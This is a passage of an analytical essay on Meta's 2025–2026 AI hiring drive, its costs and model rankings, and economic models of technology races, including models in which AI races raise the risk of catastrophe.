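Share-based pay is the value of shares granted to staff, which a company counts as a cost over the vesting period. Research and development includes most engineers' pay and part of the cost of the machines they use, so adding the rows would count some money twice. Free cash flow is cash from the business minus capital spending.

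Nearly all the recruits arrived after June 2025. Over the next twelve months, Meta's share-based pay came to $25.1 billion, about $7.2 billion more than the $18 billion it would have been at the rate of the first half of 2025. This increase is probably close to the most that the recruits' shares can have cost in the first year, since it also includes ordinary growth and awards to other staff. It excludes salaries and cash bonuses, which were smaller. The earlier illustration of fifty researchers at an average of $50 million a year, or $2.5 billion in total, is well below this figure.

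Meta's capital spending over the same twelve months was $92.4 billion, about thirteen times the increase in share-based pay. Lawsuits also cost Meta more than the recruits did. It took a $9.9 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 for a settlement with American states over teenagers' mental health, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

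Pay still affected Meta's finances. The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) reports that Meta's shares fell in October 2025 after it warned that AI hires would help push up costs the next year. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li, the finance chief, listed employee compensation before infrastructure among the reasons for higher costs. Excluding severance, she attributed the rise in pay to technical hires of the past year, "particularly AI talent". Share-based pay for the quarter was 58 per cent higher than a year earlier, although Meta had slightly fewer employees.

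The Scale AI deal makes up most of the row for unlisted companies. Meta bought another $3.1 billion of stakes in such companies in the second half of 2025, which could include its reported stake in Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross's venture fund.

Meta could pay for all this because its advertising business kept growing. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 26 per cent to $64.6 billion, and operating profit would have risen about 11 per cent without the settlement. Meta raised its forecast for total expenses in 2026 from $162–169 billion in January to $175–179 billion in October, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. Legal charges of $12.3 billion account for the whole increase.

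Meta pays for data centres long before it counts most of their cost as an expense, so the spending reduces its cash sooner than its profit. Capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter, and free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion, from plus $10.6 billion a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Long-term debt almost tripled between the end of 2024 and June 2026, to $83.7 billion, and Meta stopped buying back shares. It also plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to pay employees. This would let it keep paying staff in shares without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

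The decision that worried Li was mainly about data centres. On Cheeky Pint, Zuckerberg recalled that at the end of 2025 he was about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the new team's models. Wang said on the podcast, in remarks that Witman quotes, that Li took him aside several times at an executive gathering in Hawaii. By his account, she told him that "this model has to work" and that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Wang told the story on the day Meta launched a successful model, which may have led him to emphasise the risk. But Meta's cash flow in 2026 gives Li's warning some weight.

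The pay packages committed Meta to spending much more than the packages themselves, because Zuckerberg had recruited people partly by promising them chips and then had to buy the chips. A weak model would have left Meta with tens of billions of dollars of computing capacity bought for a lab that couldn't use it well. Meta would have had some protection, because its advertising systems also need computing power, and Zuckerberg told investors in July that companies were offering to rent Meta's capacity for well above what it had paid.

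### Who left, who stayed and who came

In August 2025, less than two months after announcing MSL, Meta divided it into four groups. TBD Lab would build the main models, FAIR would continue long-term research, Friedman would run products and applied research, and a fourth group would handle infrastructure. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the three groups other than TBD Lab, which was still hiring. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

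In November 2025 Yann LeCun announced that he would leave Meta at the end of the year, after twelve years there, to found a company working on world models, which are systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, so his departure probably did little harm to the work on Muse. But Meta lost its best-known scientist, and his departure confirmed that FAIR no longer set the direction of the company's AI research.

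The largest cut came in May 2026, when Meta eliminated about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its staff. Severance cost $1.18 billion, or about $147,000 a person. The total was about the same as six pay packages of $200 million. The few dozen researchers cost too little to be the reason for the layoffs, but remaining employees could easily compare the researchers' pay with the job cuts.

Some recruits left within weeks, and others after about a year. Wired reported in August 2025 that two researchers, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month. Jiahui Yu, one of the seven OpenAI researchers in Zuckerberg's memo of June 2025, left after about 14 months. Andrew Tulloch, the subject of the disputed $1.5 billion offer, left after about 11 months. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person briefed on the matter who said that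 Tulloch had put off leaving until Meta launched the Muse agent. His reason for leaving is not known.

Yu and Tulloch left about when one would expect if Meta had paid a large part of their compensation in the first year. The terms of their packages are not public, so the timing could be a coincidence.

Meta's losses from departures are hard to measure. When Tulloch left, his work was already in Meta's code, training methods and released models, but he could take what he had learned there to his next employer, just as Meta had hoped to gain from what its recruits knew. Counting everyone who has left MSL would not settle the question, because the total would mix star recruits with long-standing staff, and resignations with layoffs.

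Meta could still attract people. Luke Metz, who like Tulloch co-founded Thinking Machines, arrived from OpenAI two weeks before Tulloch's exit became public, and Fried reports that Metz answers directly to Wang. By October 2026, more than 200 other researchers also reported directly to Wang, according to an interview with him that Huxiu published. Wang cannot supervise that many people closely, and he describes his role as closer to a coach's. A journalist had seen a couple of dozen people in TBD Lab a year earlier, and although the two counts may not cover the same group, Meta's small lab had clearly grown.

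### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

The rebuilt team's first public model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after Zuckerberg announced the lab. Meta put it into the assistant in its apps, and by July the assistant's daily users had risen 60 per cent. Meta had rebuilt the assistant at the same time, so the model may not account for the whole increase.

Meta kept improving Muse Spark, and version 1.3, which appeared on 2 September, was the fourth release in five months. *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Wang told Bloomberg the new model could compete with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, particularly at writing code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was out by the following day, so the comparison with OpenAI was already out of date.

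The most useful outside measure is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all the main developers. The index combines about ten tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. The company changed the tests three times in the autumn of 2026. On 4 September it added two tests of office work and dropped a science test that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three days later it replaced another test and upgraded one more, according to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, and on 27 October it made a much larger revision. Comparing scores from different versions means little, so the table gives positions instead.

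| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Position | Models ahead of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Outside the top four | Claude Opus 5 (in two settings), Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Third | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 |
| 13 October | Muse Wonder Full | Third | Claude Opus 5.5 and one other |
| After the revision of 27 October | Muse Wonder | Outside the top six | Five from Anthropic and OpenAI, then Gemini 4 Argon |
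| 18 November | Muse Wonder | Lower still | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and others |

The July positions come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*. The version of Muse Spark 1.3 that came third in September was a limited preview for Meta's partners.

On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model" when Meta reported its third-quarter results. Developers could build on the standard version, while the stronger Muse Wonder Full was available only to subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's coding tool. On the index, the Full version scored 56, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The standard version scored 52, a point behind Astra. *花数百亿美元赌AI，扎克伯格终于等到Meta的翻身仗？* (刘, 2026) reports that the Full version ranked in the top three on six of the ten tests, mostly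 those of office work, business processes and scientific reasoning.

### Why Muse Wonder fell down the ranking

On the revised index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and Astra 57. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) puts the standard Muse Wonder at 44. Muse Wonder had gone from one point behind Astra to thirteen behind in two weeks, before any of the November models came out, only because the tests had changed. The new score also placed it below Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which scored 46.

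Muse Wonder may have done well on the earlier index partly because it was good at well-known tests. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60 per cent of the revised index, the first time they have been the majority. Developers find it much harder to prepare a model, even by accident, for questions they can't see. Another possibility is that the revised index measures things Meta had worked on less. Coding and science now make up half of it, while Meta had concentrated on agents that handle personal and office tasks.

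Muse Wonder scored about the same as Astra on AutomationBench, a test of business processes that stayed in the index, so Meta is close to the best at some of the work it aimed for. But the index also gives weight to coding, which early users complained about.

刘 describes two of those complaints. One user paid $14.30 for Muse Wonder to build a scene with a rocket and preferred Kimi's version, which cost $6.95. An engineer spent $200 on a game and some additions to a programming tool and found the model much worse than the ones he normally used from two leading labs. He suspected either that Meta had tuned it for benchmarks or that something was wrong with the service. Both complaints date from the first day or so and each is weak evidence alone, but a broader set of private tests has also found the model weaker than it first appeared.

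The doubts recall Llama 4, whose second-ranked version was not the one people could download. Meta behaved better this time, selling Muse Wonder Full to subscribers and openly presenting it as a separate model. Still, in both September and October, Meta's headline ranking came from a version that most developers could not build on.

Meta's announcement of Muse Wonder responded to the charge of tuning for tests by comparing tasks Meta had targeted in the later stage of training with tasks it had not. For any given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones than Muse Spark 1.3 would have. This is evidence that the newer model generalises better than Meta's older one, but Meta chose both groups of tasks and didn't include other companies' models in the comparison.

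Cost was another weakness. In October, Artificial Analysis estimated that Muse Wonder cost $4.52 per task in the index, compared with $3.26 for Astra and $5.98 for Opus 5.5. Muse Wonder's answers were fairly concise, but it read a lot of text, about 7.7 million tokens per task.

Meta has done better with cheap models. Muse Ember, released in November, matched Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, on the index at about a third of the cost per task, and no cheaper model scored as high. Its main weakness is factual knowledge: it answered only 21 per cent of questions correctly on a test of facts, mostly because it declined to answer 64 per cent of them. A good cheap model may still be worth more to Meta than third place on a ranking, because the company wants to give AI to billions of people, many of whom will never pay for it.

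By mid-November Meta was at best the fourth-strongest developer, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and possibly Moonshot. That was much better than its position in the spring of 2025, when its best released model was nowhere near the top and its largest was in trouble. But Meta has not so far taken the lead that Zuckerberg promised in his memo.

### What the models have earned

The Muse agent has had a strong start as a product. Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within about six weeks, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). Some will have tried it once and left, and even if they all stayed, they would be about 0.3 per cent of the 3.6 billion people who use Meta's apps every day.

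Direct income from AI is still small. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's apps earned $59.4 billion from advertising and just over $1 billion from everything else. Most of the growth in non-advertising income came from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions.

Meta argues that AI is already paying for itself through better advertising. Li reported several gains from language models that choose advertisements and recommend videos. But the 2025 recruits can't be responsible for many of these gains. Meta had only just begun using Muse models to sort videos by topic that quarter, and other teams had been improving its advertising systems for years.

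Meta's share price gives a more favourable picture of the hiring. The shares rose nearly 30 per cent in September 2026, the month the Muse agent came out, and in mid-October the company was worth about $1.89 trillion. A rise of that size is worth around $400 billion, more than fifty times the first year's increase in share-based pay. If the new lab accounted for even a tenth of it, the hiring would have been a bargain. But investors were also reacting to a strong advertising business, and the shares could fall just as quickly.

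### How much of the recovery the recruits explain

The first argument that the recruits helped Meta is timing. Before they arrived, Meta had no reasoning model and had doubts about Behemoth, its largest model. The recruits came from teams that had built reasoning models, and within nine months Meta released a new line of its own. Yuchen Jin, an AI entrepreneur who had doubted the hiring, wrote in October that a small elite team with a clear goal could evidently work wonders.

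Compute is the main rival explanation. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, the data centre it had promised recruits in 2025. 刘 reports that Meta's executives told Cheeky Pint that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build and about $15 billion a year to run. Meta attributes Muse Wonder's better handling of unfamiliar tasks to larger, stronger base models, meaning the models before the later stage of training. Building a larger base model mostly takes more chips, though the team also has to know how to use them.

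Compute explains the step from Muse Spark to Muse Wonder better than it explains Meta's recovery as a whole. Meta was not short of chips when it built Llama 4, and it had planned Behemoth as one of the largest models in the world, so if chips had been enough, Llama 4 should have gone better.

Zuckerberg's explanation, the third, combines the other two. He says the new models are good partly because Meta chose strong people and gave each of them plenty of compute instead of spreading it thinly. This explanation is as much about organisation as talent, and Meta could have tried the same approach with its existing staff. Wang describes a similar approach to the Muse agent. Fewer than 200 people worked on the model and product combined, and Meta deliberately kept the rest of the company from joining in.

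The agent also relied heavily on people and practices Meta already had. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that he staffed the lab with some of Meta's best existing employees as well as new hires. Wang listed more than a hundred things a personal agent should do, wrote a test for each and trained the model until a version of Muse Spark 1.3 passed them all. He called this patient work towards measured targets part of Meta's culture. Meta improves its advertising in a similar way, and Zuckerberg had blamed that method for the trouble with Llama 4. It seems to have worked well for refining a model into a product, though it had failed for designing one. Zuckerberg also said that Meta's collection of images and videos was very helpful in training models to interpret visual input.

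The idea for the agent came from outside the lab. Early in 2026 Friedman began using OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent made by Peter Steinberger, and persuaded Wang to try it. Within a week or two they had a prototype to show Meta's board. Friedman was one of the 2025 recruits, but he had built products and invested in start-ups for a living. He contributed a sense of what people would want to use, which was not what Meta had paid research scientists huge sums for.

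Some of the improvement would also have happened without the new hires. Every major developer's models got much better between 2025 and 2026, and DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight reasoning model before Meta hired anyone. Meta's old team had planned a reasoning model for 2025 and would surely have built models better than Llama 4 by late 2026. The recruits should get credit only for improvement beyond what the old team would have achieved, and nobody knows how much that would have been.

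My best estimate from this evidence is that the recruits explain much of how quickly Meta recovered between June 2025 and September 2026, and that compute explains more of what came afterwards. This estimate could easily be wrong, because nearly all the inside accounts come from Zuckerberg and Wang, who made the decisions and have reason to defend them.

### What evidence would separate the causes

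Even with perfect information, there might be no single way to divide credit for a better model between the new team and the added compute. Suppose the old team's model would score 20 on the old compute and 30 with more compute, while the new team's model would score 32 on the old compute and 50 with more. The total gain is 30 points. Counting the new team first gives the recruits 12 of those points, while counting compute first gives them 20. Neither order is more correct, because good researchers and large amounts of compute each make the other more valuable. Averaging the two orders gives the recruits 16 points and compute 14.

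Meta could estimate what its new lab added by training one model of moderate size with the Llama 4 methods and another with the Muse methods, using the same chips for the same time. If the Muse model matched the Llama 4 model's final ability after, say, a tenth of the compute, that ratio would show how much the methods had improved. Meta would then need to subtract the improvement that other developers made between Llama 4 and Muse. The remainder would be a fair measure of the lab's contribution, though it would not separate the effect of the new people from that of the new way of organising them.

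Meta could separate the recruits' contribution from that of existing staff by recording who proposed the changes that made the largest difference and where those people had worked before June 2025. Public lists of contributors would be a crude substitute because they rarely show who did what. An outsider could also look at teams inside Meta that received more compute in 2025 but few recruits. If their work improved as much as TBD Lab's, the case for the pay packages would be weaker.

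Meta will have to build its next large model without Yu and Tulloch, which should help show how much the lab depended on a few exceptional people. If it did depend on them, progress should slow unless Metz and other newcomers can replace them. If Meta keeps improving at the same pace, others in the lab have probably learned what the recruits knew, and Meta may have needed them for only a year.

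## Whether a company that falls behind in a race speeds up or slows down

Meta fell behind in the spring of 2025 and responded by spending far more. Much of the economic theory of races predicts the opposite, that a competitor far enough behind the leader cuts its effort or drops out because further effort would probably be wasted. Economists call this the discouragement effect. Its strength depends on the size of the gap, the cost of progress, the value of winning, and whether the laggard can jump ahead.

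### Patent races

The theory began with patents, where the first company to make a discovery gets most of the reward. Suppose a patent is worth $100 million and each company that stays in the race to the end spends $60 million. A company racing alone makes $40 million. If two equal companies stay in, each has an even chance of winning and loses $10 million on average, so only one can race profitably.

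Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a company that starts slightly later may have to leave the race, however small the gap. In their simplest model, both companies work at the same speed, and a company's chance of making the discovery next month depends on how long it has been doing research. The early starter will therefore be the first to reach the point where staying to the end is profitable even against a rival. The follower would still expect a loss at that moment and would have to quit. Both companies can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start.

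The follower may quit even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. To stay in, it needs some chance of becoming the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues call this change of position leapfrogging. In one version of their model, companies must make a preliminary invention before they can develop a patentable design. A follower that makes the preliminary invention first takes the lead and may force the old leader out. In another version, companies learn of each other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to zero, even a tiny lead becomes decisive again.

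In models where the follower can leapfrog the leader, companies that are nearly level compete hard, and a company drops out once it is far enough behind. Other models produce a similar pattern when companies can vary their effort. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), Grossman and Shapiro found that the leader of a two-stage race does more research than the follower, and that both do more if the follower catches up. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers also found that the leader tries harder and that effort rises as the gap narrows.

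Philippe Aghion and four co-authors applied similar reasoning to whole industries in 2005. In their model, stronger competition pushes neck-and-neck companies to innovate, because even a small lead lets one of them escape a rival that is cutting into its profits. But it discourages companies that are behind, because one that catches up will only share the market with an equally good rival. In British patent data, innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, as the model predicted. By this reasoning, Meta would earn little from selling an AI model that only matched its rivals', though it could still earn money from using one in its apps.

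*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players competing to reach a finishing line. The winner depends partly on the gap between them, but also on how much each values the prize, how patient each is and how efficiently each makes progress. A player that is behind may therefore have good reason to continue if it values the prize more than its rival does or can wait longer for it.

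### A small model of the laggard's choice

A simple contest shows how these considerations trade off. The leader has a fixed position *S*. The laggard buys *y* units of progress at a cost of *c* each, and wins a prize worth *V* with probability *y* ÷ (*S* + *y*). Its expected gain is

*V* × *y* ÷ (*S* + *y*) − *cy*.

One more unit of progress adds *VS* ÷ (*S* + *y*)² to the expected prize. The laggard should keep buying until that falls to *c*, which makes its best effort

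*y* = √(*VS* ÷ *c*) − *S*,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table uses a prize of 100.

| Leader's position | Cost per unit | Laggard's best effort | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 50 per cent | 25 |
| 81 | 1 | 9 | 10 per cent | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | about 41 | 29 per cent | about 9 |

When each unit of progress costs 1, the laggard's effort is highest if the leader's position is 25, and its best choice is then to match the leader exactly. This is a simple example of the neck-and-neck result. When the leader is at 100, the first unit of progress raises the laggard's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That gain is worth about 1, the same as its cost, so the laggard has no reason to start.

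Halving the cost brings the laggard back into the race with an effort of about 41, more than it would exert against an equal rival at the original cost. Doubling the prize has the same result, because only the ratio of *V* to *c* matters. Cheaper capital or a bigger prize can therefore keep a laggard bidding when it is so far behind that another company would give up. A laggard that escalates does not disprove the discouragement effect, since its ratio may be high enough to escape it.

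The prize, *V*, should include any loss that winning prevents. If winning would bring a company 60 and losing would cost it 40 of its existing business, *V* is 100. An established company with a lot to lose may therefore compete harder than a start-up that is equally far behind.

The model leaves out the leader's response. If the leader responds by raising its effort from 81 to 90, the laggard's optimal effort falls from 9 to about 5. The model also assumes a single prize, which exaggerates how much falling behind discourages AI companies, because several labs earn money at once and a company in fourth place still has a useful AI model.

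### Which case fits Meta

Zuckerberg argued that arriving late was riskier than wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars, in effect claiming that *V* is enormous. Meta could also pay more easily than a start-up that had to raise the money from investors, because it had advertising profits.

But *c* is the cost of a unit of progress, and Llama 4 suggested that Meta's was high. Better researchers could lower it by wasting fewer chips. With the leader at 100, a team that halves this cost makes spending worthwhile where it wasn't before. This may be part of why Meta hired researchers and bought data centres at the same time.

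The two-stage patent race fits AI better than the version in which an early start decides the winner, because new methods such as reasoning models can make some of the leader's experience less valuable. Labs also keep much of their progress private, so a laggard may hope to gain ground before the leaders notice. But the leaders could find the next method first.

Meta therefore looks most like the laggard in the last row of the table, which is far behind but has a high ratio of prize to cost. However, nobody can observe *V*, and a chief executive who overestimates it would spend as much as one who correctly believes it is that high.

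### What hiring a rival's staff changes

Unlike buying chips, hiring from the leader can set the leader back as well as add to the laggard's progress. Suppose the leader is at 81 and a group of recruits brings the laggard 5 units of progress. The laggard still wants 9 units in total, so it now has to buy only 4 and saves 5. If the recruits' departure also sets the leader back 5 units, to 76, the laggard's expected gain rises by only about another 0.6.

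A laggard that far behind gains about eight times as much from what recruits bring as from what the leader loses. For a company level with a rival at 25, the two gains are about equal. Poaching to weaken a competitor therefore makes most sense between near equals, which is another reason to think that Meta mainly wanted its recruits for their work. The leader also keeps its code and experimental results when people leave. Meta had several leaders to catch, and losses at OpenAI did not slow Google.

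Both effects vary in size. Wang and colleagues found that what recruits bring depends on the firm they leave. The leader loses more if one departure leads to others.

A bidding war for researchers also raises *c*, the cost of progress. If the leader's effort stays at 81, a 20 per cent rise in *c* cuts the laggard's optimal effort from 9 to about 1. If the prize were worth 200 instead of 100, the same rise would cut it only from 46 to 35. Meta's offers may therefore have discouraged smaller labs more than they discouraged Meta, even when those labs lost no researchers to Meta.

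### Races that could end in disaster

Models of AI races, unlike those of ordinary patent races, usually include the risk that the technology causes a disaster that harms every competitor. The best-known early example is *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), published in a journal in 2016. In this model, each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. If its safety level is 0.7, it succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

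The model also includes a measure of enmity, *e*, which runs from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses safety *s*, and the second team trails by a gap Δ. To win, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to compete as long as *s* is no greater than Δ ÷ *e*, so the leader sets *s* to Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

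The leader therefore chooses a safety level in proportion to its lead. With *e* at 1 and a gap of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the laggard halves the gap, the chance rises to 80 per cent. But when each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the greatest risks. With five teams and *e* at 1, a team of capability 4 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a team of capability 1 chooses 0.2.

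Armstrong and colleagues model teams with unequal positions, but the only thing a team gives up by racing is safety. A team that is behind has no expense to avoid by dropping out, so it stays in and takes less care. The model's numbers have no real-world units, and it doesn't include hiring.

### Racing when the expected value is negative

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

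An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a company's rivals will race whatever it does, creating a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would cost the company 300. Staying out has an expected value of −90. Joining raises the risk to 32 per cent but gives the company a one-in-four chance of a prize of 100 if there is no catastrophe. Its expected value is then 17 − 96, or −79, which is terrible but better than −90.

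*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to timing. A catastrophe harms a company equally whoever causes it, so that harm doesn't affect the company's choice between going first and going second. The fear of coming second still pushes companies to move early. For a company that has fallen behind, this weakens the usual case for quitting, because leaving the race doesn't remove the danger.

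In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each company chooses only once, so none can fall behind and then reconsider. The model also combines all resources into a single pool, with no separate role for researchers. Its results come from its structure and are not estimates of the real risk.

### Three labs and a common rule

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* presents a quantitative model of the race from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each choose a fixed share of their compute to devote to making models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab, however, destroys what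 all three stand to gain.

Racing labs spend 50 per cent of their compute on capability research and finish the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule, chosen to maximise the labs' joint profit, cuts the research share to 0.06 per cent, which lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 per cent. The labs still finish because their compute doubles every six months.

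Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would choose the 50 per cent share. The 69 months and the 6 per cent are results that depend on these inputs. If the risk from racing is 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent.

Gan measures the labs' reluctance to wait by how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. The reduction must be 0.25 per cent if the labs act together and 8.3 per cent if a lab acts alone. Of that 8.3 per cent, 0.25 points come from impatience for profits, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 from the chance to take the prize from rivals.

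A lab that slows down alone achieves little. If it adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop 27 per cent as large as the one a rule for everyone would achieve. For small changes, Gan finds that rivals might even speed up, depending on the size of the prize relative to what each lab keeps anyway.

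Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint. They argue that if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*. They differ from Gan mostly on how much rivals would slow. In Gan's analysis, rivals also slow when one lab makes a large cut, but they keep most of their speed.

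In Gan's model, two labs would spend 11 per cent on research and take about 28 months, while four would spend 95 per cent and take under 15. A laggard that stays in the race can therefore speed up the others. But the model's fourth lab is as strong as the other three, and a real laggard would put less pressure on them.

Gan does not work out what a lab that starts behind would do, but the formula for the prize can give a rough idea. A lab that will arrive a year after two equal rivals has a 17 per cent chance of winning, compared with a third for a lab level with them. Each month gained adds about 1.1 percentage points to the laggard's chance and 1.7 to the level lab's. But the laggard has less to lose in a catastrophe. As a share of what each lab stands to lose, a month's gain in odds equals 2.1 per cent for the laggard and 2.5 per cent for the level lab. A year's lag therefore weakens this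 reason to race by only about a sixth.

Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), does include a leader and a follower, though they are countries. It separates two easily confused measures of the gap between them. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and the catch-up time is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. A follower that can learn from the leader's work may be a year behind by the calendar but need much less than a year to catch up. The follower's lower productivity and slower safety research are assumptions of the scenario. Neither of Gan's papers models the hiring of researchers.

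### A laggard that always races

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower pace. Either company can change speed at any time, whether it is ahead or behind. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Once the more advanced company moves beyond what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible.

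What happens depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety:

- **Low danger:** both companies race, and they can't sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety.
- **Intermediate danger:** racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other.
- **High danger:** racing at all times is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

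In the restrained outcome, the company behind always races. The leader may pause, let the follower catch up, and then advance with it only as fast as safety allows. The danger depends only on the leader's capability, so the follower adds none while catching up. Slowing down would also make the leader less willing to wait, which gives the follower a reason to keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the intermediate case with a leader at 0.20, exactly on the safety line, and a follower at 0.10. If the follower will race forever regardless, a leader that slows until the follower draws level and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial rate of profit. Racing from the start earns 0.3448, about 1.5 per cent more, so the leader races. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper does not estimate which case describes the real industry.

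Development has no direct cost in Fudenberg and Koh's model (*c* is zero, in terms of the small contest), so the follower never has a reason to stop because of expense. Its constant racing is therefore weak evidence about whether a real laggard would give up. The patent models include the cost of research but leave out disaster, while a laggard like Meta faces both research costs and the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also leave out hiring, so a follower in their model cannot catch up by taking the leader's staff.

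Secrecy encourages racing in both kinds of model. In patent-race models, a company that is behind can stay in the race when the leader learns of its progress late. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new AI models before releasing them, because a company that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models two identical companies that start level and can each stop once, permanently. When news of a stop travels slowly, each company wants to stop second, and if it travels slowly enough, neither may ever stop.

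### How people play when they fall behind

Laboratory games offer a small test of these ideas. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' positions in the race affected how much risk they took. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares people with language models in the same game, gives the rules. In each round, a company can take a safe step, which costs money and moves it forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moves it forward by 1.5 but raises its risk of a setback. From the fifth round on, the race has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front wins the prize, and a company that suffers a setback loses everything it has earned.

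An unsafe step gains half a unit on a rival that plays safe, so a player who is one unit behind needs two unsafe rounds to draw level. This makes unsafe play tempting for someone slightly behind. The finding about race position needs repeating because it came from exploratory analysis, not a test the researchers had committed to in advance. The setback harms only the player who took the risk, whereas the disasters in models of AI races are shared. The rules also give players no way to leave the race, so the game can show a player who is behind taking more risk but cannot show one giving up.

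## What other AI developers did when they fell behind

Unlike players in that laboratory race, companies can drop out, and since 2024 several developers that trailed the leaders have had to decide whether to keep competing. Google and Microsoft paid start-ups for their staff, and xAI merged with SpaceX to raise more money. Apple licensed a rival's technology. Several start-ups stopped trying to build the strongest models.

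### Google and Microsoft pay for people

Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. According to NDTV's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Rehire AI Genius To Co-Lead Gemini*, he quit Google in 2021 after it refused to launch a chatbot he had built with his colleague Daniel De Freitas. The two founded Character.AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and Google spent 2023 trying to catch up.

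Google was not far behind when it brought Shazeer back in August 2024. An experimental Gemini model briefly took first place on Chatbot Arena that month. Google was bidding as a near equal, and the race models predict that competitors make the most effort when they are nearly level.

According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the share price when they last valued Character.AI at $1 billion. That implies shareholders received about $2.5 billion of the reported $2.7 billion. Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake. The founders took 30 researchers with them, out of about 130 employees, so the price was about $84 million for each person who moved.

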